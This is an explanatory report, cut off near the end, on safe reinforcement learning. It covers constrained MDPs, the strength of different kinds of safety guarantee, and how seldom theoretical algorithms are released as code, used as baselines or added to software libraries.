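# Why so many theoretical safe reinforcement learning algorithms are never implemented or tested

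## What is safe reinforcement learning, and what does “provably safe” mean?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error. The agent receives a reward that depends on the result of its actions, and over many attempts it comes to favour the actions that bring more reward. Its errors can do damage on a road or in a power grid, though not in a video game. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn this way without causing unacceptable harm.

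*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff et al., 2021) describes a field that grew from tens of publications to more than a thousand in a few years. Much of this literature consists of algorithms with a mathematical proof of some safety property. Many of these algorithms have no public code, no experiment beyond a toy problem and no users besides their authors. How much that matters depends on what the proofs establish, and researchers use "safe" for several different properties.

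### A robot beside a cliff

In *Cliff Walking*, an exercise from Gymnasium, a widely used library of practice environments, a player crosses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The player starts in the bottom-left corner, the goal is the bottom-right corner, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. The player loses one point for each ordinary step. A player who steps into the cliff loses 100 points and returns to the start.

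We will call the player a robot. Its position is the *state*. There are 37 states, because the robot never comes to rest in the cliff and the game ends at the goal. The *action* is a move up, right, down or left, and the *reward* is the number of points gained or lost at each step. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. One attempt at the game is an *episode*. The states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving from one state to another make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of RL. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

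The quickest route runs along the cliff edge and takes 13 steps. A route one row higher takes 15. In the standard version, where the robot never slips, the edge route is better. Gymnasium also offers a slippery version, in which the robot sometimes moves at right angles to the direction it chose, and this makes the edge route dangerous. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that a robot on the edge route falls on average once in ten crossings, that a robot one row higher never falls, and that a fall adds no time.

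A designer can discourage falls with a fixed penalty, like the 100 points above. Walking along the edge saves two steps but adds a tenth of the penalty on average, so the robot takes the edge if the penalty is under 20 points and walks a row higher if it is over 20. Nobody could know that threshold without first solving the problem. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei used this difficulty to argue for keeping safety out of the reward altogether. A designer can't convert a desired level of safety into the right penalty before running the algorithm. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing.

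### A limit on expected cost

Their alternative, already common in the field, is the constrained MDP (CMDP). Alongside the reward $r_t$ at each step $t$ there is a separate cost $c_t$, and the designer sets a limit $d$ on its expected total:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over everything that can happen under it. For the robot, let $c_t$ be 1 when it falls and 0 otherwise, and let $d$ be 0.05, or one fall in twenty crossings. The best policy is then to toss a coin and take the edge route on heads and the higher route on tails. This randomness is typical of CMDPs, which may have no deterministic optimal policy, whereas an ordinary MDP always has one.

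The most common way to solve a CMDP is the Lagrangian method, which brings the penalty back but adjusts it automatically. The agent trains on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. After each round $k$ the algorithm compares the expected cost $C(\pi_k)$ of the current policy with the limit and updates the weight:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\{0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(C(\pi_k) - d)\}$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. On the cliff, $\lambda$ starts at zero and the robot takes the edge. Its expected cost of 0.1 is over the limit, so $\lambda$ climbs. Once $\lambda$ passes 20 the robot switches to the higher route, where its cost is zero, and $\lambda$ starts to sink. Below 20 the robot is back on the edge. A robot that always takes the best route for the current $\lambda$ will swing between the two for ever. Averaged over episodes its cost is right, but it never settles on the coin toss. Gentler updates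 soften the swings without removing the problem, and Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point to practical experiments in which other researchers saw the same oscillation.

### Safe after training and safe during it

A robot that starts out knowing nothing about the dry grid could learn a route with Q-learning, one of the oldest RL algorithms. Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate of future reward for every action in every state, and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. To discover anything new, it must also act at random now and then, say one step in ten. The robot learns that the shortest route runs along the edge, and as it walks there, a random step occasionally takes it over. Once training ends and the random steps are switched off, it never falls again, so the final policy is perfectly safe even though the robot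 fell many times while learning it.

A fall during training is harmless in a simulator but can do damage on a real machine. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the average cost over the whole of training as well as the cost of the final policy. They see a basic obstacle for standard algorithms that don't store past experience, because these algorithms must keep having accidents in order to learn about them.

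Theorists measure the same thing with two running totals over $K$ episodes:

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V^{*} - V^{\pi_k}\big), \qquad \text{Violation}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(C(\pi_k) - d\big)$$

$V^{\pi_k}$ is the expected reward of the policy in episode $k$, and $V^{*}$ is that of the best policy within the cost limit. Regret is the total reward lost while learning, and constraint violation is the total excess cost. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) analyses four algorithms for learning in an unknown CMDP and proves that both totals grow no faster than roughly $\sqrt{K}$. Quadrupling the number of episodes therefore roughly doubles the bound, and the average excess cost per episode shrinks towards zero.

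Efroni and colleagues point out that the bound for their two Lagrangian algorithms covers the sum as written above, including its negative terms, so a very safe episode can cancel out an unsafe one. Over 1,000 episodes, the swinging robot spends 500 on the edge, each 0.05 over the limit, and 500 a row higher, each 0.05 under. Its total violation is zero, but it would be 25 if we counted only the positive terms. Müller and colleagues call the stricter measure *strong* regret, and observe that driving with excessive care in one episode does not make up for hitting a wall in the one before.

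Even the strict measure concerns averages, though. Only the coin-tossing robot has zero violation by that measure, but it falls as often in the long run as the swinging robot.

### Three strengths of claim

Definitions of safety vary more widely than the CMDP suggests. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) lists several, including never entering a state that humans have labelled unsafe, acting in line with human wishes, and always being able to return to any state already visited. Falling off the cliff counts as safe under the last definition, because the robot reappears at the start and can try again.

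What matters more for reading a proof is how strong the claim is. Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels.

**Soft constraints** encourage safety. The penalty is one, and in their scheme so is the CMDP's limit on expected total cost. A rigorous theorem about a CMDP can therefore still be about a soft constraint. Soft constraints are attractive because the agent can learn from experience alone, with no model of its surroundings. Their weakness is that you can infer little about any one run from an average. If an agent falls ten times in one of a hundred crossings, or once in each of ten, the expected cost is 0.1 falls per crossing either way, but the chance of a crossing with a fall is 1% in the first case and 10% in the second. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) criticizes CMDP methods for this reason, arguing that a limit on expected cost is an indirect and often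 poor way to bound the probability of reaching an unsafe region.

**High-probability guarantees** establish that safety holds except with a small, stated probability $\delta$, but what counts as "safety" varies between papers. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one form of the constraint requires the agent to stay inside a set of safe states for the whole episode with probability at least $1-\delta$, which limits the probability of a fall. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves a stronger-sounding guarantee of "zero constraint violation" throughout learning. This means that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy the agent uses has an *expected* cost within the limit, so with $d$ at 0.05, a robot may still fall once in twenty crossings. The algorithm also needs to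 know a strictly safe policy from the start, which it follows until it has enough data to try others.

The risk also grows with repetition. If $\delta$ is 1% for each crossing, a robot that makes a hundred independent crossings has up to a 63% chance of falling at least once.

**Hard guarantees** rule out unsafe states completely, if the stated model is correct. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reserves the term "provably safe" for methods that do this during both training and operation. These methods usually rely on a safety filter that checks each action and blocks or replaces unsafe ones.

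On the slippery grid, a filter can guarantee that the robot never falls, but the robot will be slow. The filter has to forbid every move that could end in the cliff. In the row above the cliff, a sideways step might slip downwards, so the only permitted move is up. In the starting cell even "up" is forbidden, because a slip to the right lands in the cliff. There the robot can only push against the left-hand wall until a slip carries it upwards. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) accordingly recommends hard constraints where a single violation would be catastrophic, and soft ones for exploration in simulation or for harm that the system can recover from.

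The safety guarantee depends mostly on the proviso about the model. Krasowski and colleagues require a model that covers everything relevant to safety that the real system might do, and say their methods do not apply without one. The main theorem of *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) establishes safety in training and deployment, assuming a perfect filter. If the floor is icier than the model allows and the robot slides two cells instead of one, it can end up in the cliff even though the proof is correct.

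### Three research groups

Most of this work comes from three loosely separated groups. *RL theorists* study how small regret and violation can be when the agent does not know the CMDP in advance. They mostly work with tabular methods, which store a separate estimate for every pair of state and action (148 estimates for the 37 positions and four moves on the cliff), and they typically prove bounds that hold with high probability. *Control and formal-methods researchers* derive guarantees, often hard ones, from a model of the machine. *Deep RL researchers* use neural networks to represent the policy, the values or the model, which lets them handle camera images and many-jointed robots. They generally settle for soft constraints and judge algorithms by their scores on shared benchmarks.

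According to Brunke and colleagues, control theory offers guarantees under known operating conditions, while RL adapts readily to new ones but gives up formal assurance. People do cross the boundaries. For instance, Lagrangian methods are popular with deep RL practitioners, and theorists study them too.

### Four stages from proof to adoption

A published algorithm may have reached any of four stages. One is a *proof*, which establishes that the algorithm, as written in mathematics, has some property whenever the assumptions hold. A proof can hold even if no computer could run the algorithm in reasonable time. Müller and colleagues, for example, mention an earlier convergence proof for a hypothetical algorithm whose updates have no efficient implementation.

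*Runnable code* is a separate achievement, and it often implements a practical variant of the algorithm in which approximations replace steps that the proof needs. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) argues that researchers define RL algorithms on MDPs, program them somewhat independently of those definitions, and then test them on benchmarks whose relation to any MDP is vague. One of Castro's examples is whether losing a life ends the episode in Atari games. By default, it does in two popular software libraries but not in two others, and the choice can change an agent's scores considerably.

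The next step is a *test that could fail*. When Krasowski and colleagues ran hard-guarantee methods on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, all of them stayed safe, as the theory implied, and the open question was which learned best. Ray and colleagues ran a riskier test on Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a deep RL algorithm from 2017 that solves a small constrained problem at every update to stay within a cost limit throughout training. Across 18 simulated robot tasks, the amount by which CPO's final policies exceeded the limit was, on average, 59% of the amount for an algorithm that ignored safety. The figure for the simpler Lagrangian methods was 2 to 3%, but they earned less than half of CPO's reward. Ray and colleagues blamed approximation errors in CPO and noted that the result contradicted the original CPO paper.

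*Adoption* means that people other than the authors use the algorithm, as a baseline, in a library or in a deployed system. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests its method on humanoid and aerial robots, which is a demanding test but not adoption, because the team was running its own method.

A theorem without code can still be useful. Liu and colleagues showed that knowing one strictly safe policy in advance is enough to keep every policy within the limit with high probability, which is useful to anyone who writes the program. In 2020, Efroni and colleagues could not rule out the problem of cancelling errors for Lagrangian methods and left the question open. Four years later, Müller and colleagues answered it for the tabular case by adding a term that damps the oscillation and proving that strong regret then grows more slowly than the number of episodes. In their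 small experiments, the undamped algorithms failed to achieve this.

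## How many safe reinforcement learning papers come with code?

No published study counts how many papers across the whole safe RL literature come with code. The nearest substitute is *Safe-Reinforcement-Learning-Baselines* (chauncygu, 2022), a public reading list on GitHub that accompanies the review by Gu and colleagues. Each entry has either a link marked "Code" or the words "Not Find Code". Readers can add papers or report errors, and the latest change was in April 2025.

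In a count made for this report, 53 of the 177 entries in the list's single-agent part (30%) link to code. The count leaves out the multi-agent part, which has only eight entries. The years below come from the list and are occasionally a year off.

| Year on the list | Entries | With code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–2016 | 31 | 3 | 10% |
| 2017–2019 | 43 | 14 | 33% |
| 2020–2021 | 52 | 22 | 42% |
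| 2022–2025 | 51 | 14 | 27% |
| All | 177 | 53 | 30% |

The low figure for the early years is unsurprising, since ten of those 31 entries date from 2008 or before and GitHub only opened in 2008. The drop after 2021 is more surprising, and probably comes partly from outdated labels. Of the 51 latest entries, 24 are listed as preprints, papers that authors post online before a journal or conference accepts them. Only 5 of the 24 have code (21%), compared with 9 of the other 27 (33%). Authors often release code only after acceptance, and by then people may have stopped checking the label. *Safe and Balanced*, a method for trading off reward against safety, is on the list twice, as a 2024 preprint without code and as a 2025 journal article with it. The 33% is still below the 42% for 2020 and 2021, but with so few entries the gap is only two or three papers.

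### Errors in the labels

Three other papers appear twice. *Trial without Error*, in which a person steps in to block an agent's dangerous actions, also has both labels. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* and a paper on giving agents an "intrinsic fear" of catastrophes are labeled "Not Find Code" both times. Merging the four pairs leaves 173 papers, 53 of them with code.

More seriously, the list omits existing code for some papers. A check of three well-known algorithms marked "Not Find Code" found code for all three.

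The first is SafeMDP, which Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) introduced in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. It explores an MDP without knowing in advance which states and actions are safe. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates an unknown function and the uncertainty of each estimate. The GitHub repository *befelix/SafeMDP* contains the paper's code, with documentation and an example.

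SafeOpt, from 2015, tunes a system's settings while trying to avoid unsafe ones. Python users can install the *SafeOpt* package with a single command. It contains both the original algorithm and an adapted version.

The third is Sauté RL, which Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues presented in *Saute RL* (2022). Their method adds the agent's remaining safety budget to its state, so that the policy can account for how much of that budget it has used. The software page *Sauté and Simmer RL* (Sootla, 2022) points to the official code in a public Huawei repository. OmniSafe, a library of safe RL algorithms, has two further implementations. The list still labels Sauté RL a preprint, although it appeared at ICML, a major machine learning conference, in 2022.

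The search also found code for two papers by overlapping teams, both labeled "Not Find Code". The Huawei code covers Simmer, a sequel to Sauté RL, and befelix has a second repository, *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, with the code for a 2018 paper of the same name.

With these five corrections, the count becomes 58 of 173, or 34%. The true share is probably higher, but finding code in all three searches doesn't show that most of the negative labels are mistaken. SafeMDP, SafeOpt and Sauté RL are better known than most papers on the list, and well-known algorithms are the most likely to have code somewhere.

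The label "Code" can refer to code written by anyone, not just the paper's authors. Of the 53 links, 14 lead to folders inside the list's own repository, and three of those lead to the same folder. The link for CPO, the deep RL algorithm from 2017, goes to a copy of the software that Ray and colleagues released with their benchmark. That may be enough for someone who wants to run CPO, but checking the 2017 experiments requires the program that produced them, which the link doesn't provide.

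### Do papers with theorems share less code?

The list doesn't label theory papers, but a simple way to pick them out is to look for titles that contain "regret", "sample complexity" (the amount of experience an algorithm needs) or a word beginning with "convergen". Two of the eight matching entries have code (25%), compared with 51 of the other 169 (30%).

That difference means nothing, because one more link would put the theory papers ahead. The rule also misses many theory papers. The regret analysis by Efroni and colleagues, *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, has none of the words in its title, and neither does the zero-violation paper by Liu and colleagues. Both are labelled "Not Find Code". Adding titles with "provably", "guarantee" or "violation" raises the number of theory entries to 17, of which 4 have code (24%), compared with 49 of the remaining 160 (31%). The gap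 is in the expected direction but still small, and the wider rule also includes deep RL and control papers whose titles mention a guarantee.

Titles are a crude guide, and the comparison also mixes decades and fields with very different habits of sharing code. A fairer test would compare papers from roughly the same year and venue, which requires knowing how common it was to share code at each venue.

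### What was normal at three conferences

In *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* (2023), Zhou, Brunke and colleagues looked for code in papers from 2016 to 2021 at one leading conference in each of three fields: NeurIPS for machine learning, ICRA for robotics and CDC for control theory. They wrote programs to search all the papers they could collect, and ran them in August and early September 2022.

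For NeurIPS, the program first searched each paper for a link to GitHub. If it found none, it looked up the title on Papers with Code, a website that matched papers with software. For 2021, the team could instead use the conference's submission site, which had a field for code. For ICRA and CDC, the program looked for a link on each paper's page in the online library of the IEEE, the engineering society behind both conferences.

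At NeurIPS, the share of papers with code rose from 27.6% in 2016 to 49.1% in 2018 and 69.7% in 2019, and stayed above 60% after that. ICRA's share exceeded 5% only once, and was almost 5% in 2021. CDC's share first exceeded 2% in 2021, when it reached 2.6%, or fewer than 30 of the 1,097 accepted papers. Even so, the shares at ICRA and CDC had both at least tripled since 2016.

The numbers are undercounts. Zhou and colleagues searched mainly on GitHub, so they could miss code on other sites or on a researcher's own page. For NeurIPS 2019, the organizers of the conference's reproducibility programme had counted 74.4%, which is 4.7 points higher than Zhou and colleagues' figure. Zhou and colleagues knew of no comparable figures for ICRA and CDC. Their search was also more thorough for NeurIPS, where they checked Papers with Code if a paper had no link. The method may therefore explain some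 of the gap between the fields, but hardly a gap of ten or twenty times.

Robotics and control researchers have reasons to share less code. Zhou and colleagues point out that robotics code is often tied to one laboratory's hardware and doesn't transfer easily to another's. Control is traditionally a theoretical field. Zhou and colleagues also mention the extra work of preparing code for release and the risk of releasing code with mistakes.

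The 20.6-point jump at NeurIPS between 2018 and 2019 coincided with a new reproducibility checklist and a call for papers that encouraged authors to submit code. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the programme worked. It probably did help, but the share had already risen by 21.5 points over the previous two years, or nearly 11 points a year, and that trend alone would have produced about half of the jump. There was also no comparable conference without a checklist, since the shares at ICRA and CDC started near zero. Authors can submit code only if they have written some, so whether such rules could have led to more safe RL algorithms being implemented or tested is a separate question.

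Safe RL papers at NeurIPS came with code about as often as papers on other subjects. Gu's list has 14 single-agent entries from NeurIPS between 2019 and 2021, and 8 of them (57%) have code. That is a little below the rate for the conference as a whole, but with only 14 entries, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Judging by their titles, the six papers without code are all theory. One is the zero-violation paper by Liu and colleagues. Another proves that constrained RL has "zero duality gap", meaning that the Lagrangian version of the problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one. A third is about CMDPs with an adversarial loss, and the other three are about regret and related trade-offs in risk-sensitive RL. Two of those three have the same link, so there may be only five papers.

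The eight papers with code include deep RL algorithms, a method for training agents on constraints written in ordinary English, and a few papers with substantial theory. One of these, on "concave-convex and knapsack settings", analyses tabular problems much like those in the regret literature. Papers with theorems can therefore have code too, but in this small group the papers without code are all ones whose main contribution is a theorem. This pattern comes from about a dozen papers sorted by hand. It is consistent with the idea that theoretical papers lack code more often than other safe RL papers, a difference the title rules were too crude to detect.

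### Learning-based control, ten years on

Zhou and colleagues' count stops at 2021. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, published in October 2026 by Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, provides a later count for control. It covers CDC special sessions on combining machine learning with control from 2016 to 2025. Of the 182 papers in those sessions, 38 (20.9%) released code. Schoellig and colleagues call this an encouraging basis with substantial room for improvement.

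The 20.9% isn't directly comparable with the 2.6% for CDC in 2021. The CDC figure covers every paper at the conference in a single year, while the 20.9% covers ten years of invited papers on a subject close to machine learning, where sharing code is more common. The searches also differed. Schoellig and colleagues looked for links in each abstract, then searched GitHub for repositories whose description page cited the paper's preprint number, and checked by hand that the repositories existed. This finds code that the paper itself never mentions, but it misses such code if the paper has no preprint or the description page leaves out the number.

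The sessions also cover more than safe RL. They include methods for learning a model of a machine from data and for tuning an ordinary controller, as well as some reinforcement learning. The figure suggests that, on the control side of the field, about one paper in five had findable code, even among researchers particularly interested in learning.

Angela Schoellig co-wrote the 2023 study, the 2026 review and the robotics survey by Brunke and colleagues, all of which argue for more open code. The counts therefore do not come from independent groups, but that is no reason to doubt them, since they were published with their methods.

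### Do papers with code have more influence?

Missing code would matter less if papers without it were read and cited just as much, so Zhou and colleagues compared citations among papers from the same year. At NeurIPS, the median paper with code had at least as many citations as the median paper without code in every year they examined. The most cited 1% of papers from 2016 to 2020 all had code. The pattern was mostly the same at ICRA and CDC, but so few papers there had code that the team warned against drawing strong conclusions.

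They found a larger difference among older papers. Among papers more than four years old, the upper quartile of citations (the number that a quarter of the papers exceed) grew by less than 20% a year for those without code and by 79% for those with code. Zhou and colleagues also compared citations with GitHub stars, which users give to software they like or want to keep track of. NeurIPS papers whose code had more stars tended to have more citations, and the link was usually stronger for older papers.

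In places they describe all this as the positive impact of releasing code. Their data can't establish that, for several reasons.

Authors choose whether to release code, so papers with code may differ from papers without it in other ways that affect citations. A large team with good engineers may be more likely both to publish clean software and to write a widely cited paper. Authors may also put more effort into code for a result they expect to be popular. The subject matters too, because many experimental papers will cite a deep RL method that they can use as a point of comparison, whereas a regret bound will mostly be cited by other theorists. The bound would have fewer citations even if its authors had released perfect code.

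Citations can also lead to code. Papers with Code accepted implementations by people other than the authors, and the search took place up to six years after publication. A much-cited paper from 2016 therefore had years to attract an implementation from a reader, so its citations could be the reason it is in the group with code. Stars have a similar problem, since people who hear about a famous paper look at its software.

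Zhou and colleagues collected all the citations at one time, so the 79% comes from comparing papers of different ages, not from following the same papers as they aged. Only about a quarter of NeurIPS papers had code in 2016, but more than two thirds did by 2019. The early papers with code were a more select group, and might have been cited more than other papers of their time for that reason alone.

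To show that releasing code increases citations, a study would have to track papers whose code was released late and check whether their citations changed at that point, or offer help with releasing code to a random half of a conference's authors. Nobody appears to have tried either in safe RL. Code quite plausibly helps an algorithm spread, since running someone else's program takes an afternoon and rewriting it from equations can take weeks. The size of the effect is unknown, and citations would be an imperfect measure of it because a researcher can cite a theorem without wanting to run the algorithm.

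### Experiments without code

A paper can report an experiment without releasing its code, so "Not Find Code" doesn't mean that nobody ran the algorithm. Eleven of the papers with that label also appear in a table where Brunke and colleagues recorded the task each method was tested on, and all eleven methods had been tested on something.

Four of the papers involve navigating to a goal. Wachi and colleagues (2018) used Gaussian processes, Lütjens and colleagues (2019) used estimates of a neural network's uncertainty, and Liang and colleagues (2018) used a faster Lagrangian method. Chow and colleagues (2018) used Lyapunov functions, which control theorists use to prove that a system stays within bounds by tracking a single number. A year later the same group extended its approach to continuous actions and added legged locomotion. Choi and colleagues (2020) also worked on locomotion, and Bharadhwaj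 and colleagues (2021) tested their method on both legged locomotion and robot arm tasks.

The remaining four papers come from control research. Wang and colleagues (2018) had a quadrotor follow a set path, and Fisac and colleagues (2019) also tested their safety framework on following a path. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) tested their safety filter on keeping a system stable, and Mannucci and colleagues (2018) tested their method on the same kind of task.

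An older example is a 2012 paper by Moldovan and Abbeel on limiting risk in MDPs. Gu and colleagues report that its test used a grid world, the same kind of problem as the robot beside the cliff.

This is not a random sample. Brunke and colleagues were surveying robotics, so they had little reason to include papers containing only proofs in their table. The eleven papers show that the label is a poor guide to whether an experiment took place, but we can't use them to estimate how often regret papers contain one.

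Brunke and colleagues sorted the evaluations in their survey into abstract numerical examples, simulated robots and real robots. Research on learning a machine's uncertain dynamics relied heavily on numerical examples, often a few equations that didn't describe any particular machine. Research on encouraging safety in RL mostly used simulation, often with a physics engine such as MuJoCo, though grid worlds were common too. Methods that certify a learned controller, including safety filters, had the largest share of experiments on real robots, but most of their tests were still simulated.

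Only a minority of this work had public code. Sharing code was more common in RL than in control, but Brunke and colleagues warn that RL results are still hard to reproduce because they often depend on careful tuning of an algorithm's settings. They also note that many of the methods had been demonstrated only on toy problems, and that moving them to robots with many joints and sensors is not trivial.

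## Which algorithms do later researchers cite, compare against and reuse?

Researchers can test their own algorithm thoroughly without anyone else using it. Others who take an interest may cite it, compare against it in their experiments, or add it to a shared software library. Counts of citations, comparisons and reuse can differ widely for the same algorithm.

### Nine papers to follow

The nine papers compared here date from 2016 to 2021. They were hand-picked, so they can illustrate a pattern but can't show how common it is.

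Four of these papers come from regret theory. Efroni and colleagues analysed ways of learning in an unknown CMDP, and Ding and colleagues (2021) proposed a Lagrangian algorithm in *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization*. Liu and colleagues (2021) showed how to keep every policy within the cost limit with high probability. *DOPE* (Bura, Hasanzadezonuzy and colleagues, 2021) also requires the expected cost to stay within the limit in every episode, and combines optimism about what exploration will find with pessimism about the constraint.

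Two papers use Gaussian processes. The first, by Turchetta and colleagues (2016), introduced SafeMDP. The second, *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* by Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues (2017), defines safety as stability, which in control theory means that a system settles down instead of diverging.

One paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem, Topcu and colleagues, 2018), comes from formal methods. The designer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually happen. Alshiekh and colleagues use that rule to construct a "shield", which monitors the agent's actions and corrects only those that would break the rule.

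The last two are deep RL papers. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) introduced the PID Lagrangian method, which uses a standard kind of feedback controller to adjust the weight on cost. An ordinary Lagrangian update responds only to the accumulated excess cost. The PID version also responds to the current excess and how fast it is changing, which reduces swings between too much caution and too little.

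### What a citation count includes

Ranking the nine by citations would require taking all the counts from one index on the same day, because counts can differ greatly between indexes. The academic index Scinapse lists 321 citations for the shielding paper, while another index, AMiner, lists 692. Neither figure is dated, so some of the gap may be due to timing. Mixing counts from the two indexes could easily put the nine in the wrong order.

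Even a consistent ranking would be weak evidence of use. Tahamtan and Bornmann (2019), in *What Do Citation Counts Measure?*, reviewed 41 studies of why researchers cite one another. Some citations acknowledge an intellectual debt, while others help persuade readers that a claim is sound or satisfy a journal or reviewer who wants certain papers mentioned. Tahamtan and Bornmann conclude that only a small percentage of citations are influential. One study they summarize used a computer to sort 345 citation passages from 40 engineering papers and put about 14% in the category "compare". A comparison can be just a sentence of contrast, so the share of citations that involve running someone else's method could be smaller.

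No comparable study covers safe RL, but one from software engineering shows how to distinguish reuse from mere citation. Since 2013 the Mining Software Repositories conference has had a track for papers that mainly offer a dataset to other researchers. Kotti, Kravvaritis and colleagues (2021), in *Standing on Shoulders or Feet?*, collected 81 such papers, including a few from before the track existed, looked up everything that cited them, and read the citing studies to see whether they had used the data. Of 1,169 citations, 440 (38%) were "strong", meaning that the citing study had used the data. Most of the remaining "weak" citations simply mentioned the dataset as an example.

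The 38% concerns datasets in another field, and there is no reason to expect the same figure for algorithms. The figure for algorithms might well be lower, since a dataset paper is published mainly so that people will use the data, whereas people may cite an algorithm paper only for a theorem in it. Two other findings by Kotti and colleagues are more useful, as warnings about what to look for. First, use was very uneven. Two datasets accounted for just over half of the strong citations, and 28 of the 81 datasets had none. Second, a fair amount of the use came from the teams that made the data. They had reused 37 of the datasets, and nobody else had reused 15 of those.

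Kotti and colleagues classed a citation as weak if the citing study borrowed a paper's methods but not its data, which happened 47 times. That rule needs to change for safe RL, because borrowing the method is a substantial use of an algorithm with a proof. A theorist who reuses a set of assumptions or a step in a regret proof has built on the earlier paper, even if nobody has ever run the algorithm. It therefore makes sense to distinguish between citations that only mention an algorithm, those that reuse its theory, and those that run it in an experiment.

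### A 2026 paper that cites five of the nine and runs none

A good place to try this is *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, which Wendl, As and colleagues presented in 2026 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. Their algorithm, SOOPER, falls back on a cautious policy when necessary as it learns. They prove that, with high probability, it stays within a limit on expected cost throughout learning, and they bound its regret. The regret papers offer the same kinds of guarantee, so if their algorithms are ever used as baselines (existing methods that a new one is compared against), one would expect to find them here.

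Wendl and colleagues cite five of the nine papers, those by Ding, Bura, Turchetta, Berkenkamp, Achiam and their respective colleagues, but run none of the algorithms in them. Their baselines in simulation are SAILR (a 2021 algorithm for safe exploration), CRPO (an algorithm for solving CMDPs) and a standard Lagrangian method they call Primal-Dual. On a real remote-controlled race car, they run only SOOPER, CRPO and the cautious starting policy.

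They cite the five in different ways. The experiments start on page 8, but according to the page numbers in the reference list, CPO and the paper by Ding and colleagues are cited only on page 2, in the survey of related work. The survey cites the Ding paper in one bracket with seven others on discrete CMDPs, including the one by Turchetta and colleagues. A separate sentence describes the approach of Bura and colleagues as similar to SOOPER but limited to small tabular problems. Their paper is cited again on page 6 as an example of learning in two phases, first finding out what is safe and only then pursuing reward.

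SOOPER draws more heavily on the 2017 paper by Berkenkamp and colleagues. Its guarantees depend on four assumptions, two of which Wendl and colleagues credit to that paper. One limits how abruptly the machine's behaviour, the reward and the cost can change from one state or action to the next. The other limits how complicated the unknown behaviour can be, which makes it possible to generalize from limited data. The 2017 paper was still contributing to new theorems nine years later, but a count of baselines would miss this contribution because nobody ran its algorithm in this case.

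The older methods were probably known when the baselines were chosen, because Andreas Krause co-wrote the 2026 paper and both Gaussian process papers in the set. Wendl and colleagues give a reason for leaving out the algorithms for discrete CMDPs. These algorithms guarantee safety throughout learning, but scaling them to high-dimensional problems is "computationally hard". The tasks in Wendl and colleagues' paper include a simulated humanoid and a pendulum that the agent sees only through camera images.

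They also explain that they chose CRPO and Primal-Dual because practitioners would typically use such methods to refine a policy trained in simulation or on recorded data. This is a sensible way to pick a baseline, but it favours methods already in use. An algorithm that nobody uses doesn't become a baseline, so fewer people have a reason to program it.

Theorems alone don't seem to stop later researchers from citing, comparing against or reusing an algorithm. CRPO comes from a 2021 paper by Xu, Liang and Lan with "convergence guarantee" in its title. SAILR has a guarantee too, about the quality of its final policy, although Wendl and colleagues object that it depends on a condition nobody has shown to hold. CRPO lacks the guarantee of safety *during* learning that the regret papers by Liu, Bura and their colleagues provide.

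One paper can't show how often this happens, and two others discussed earlier suggest that it depends on who is doing the comparing. For their 2019 benchmark, Ray and colleagues ran CPO and several Lagrangian methods but nothing from regret theory or formal methods. Joshua Achiam co-wrote both the benchmark and the CPO paper, so this was partly an author reusing his own earlier algorithm, as with many of the datasets in software engineering. Müller and colleagues (2024), who are theorists, ran small tabular experiments with undamped Lagrangian algorithms of the type that Efroni and colleagues had analysed. Theorists may therefore use regret algorithms as baselines more often than a search of deep RL papers would suggest.

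A fair count would also have to allow for timing. Several groups were working on regret in unknown CMDPs in 2020, and they couldn't have compared their algorithms with ones still being written. But timing doesn't explain the choices in the 2026 paper, because all nine papers had been public for years by then. In the software engineering study, the use of most datasets peaked in their second year.

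### What the software libraries contain

A library collects algorithms in a common format so that researchers can run a baseline without writing the code themselves. If an algorithm is in a library, somebody thought it was worth programming, often somebody other than its inventors.

The first such collection for safe RL was OpenAI's safety-starter-agents, which Ray and colleagues released with their benchmark in 2019. It included CPO and Lagrangian versions of TRPO and PPO, two standard deep RL algorithms. According to *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), the collection contained four "classical" algorithms in all, and OpenAI never updated it. It also relied on an old version of TensorFlow that Google has since retired.

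Ji and colleagues at Peking University built OmniSafe to fill the gap. Their 2023 paper lists 33 algorithms and the source of each. The grouping below simplifies theirs.

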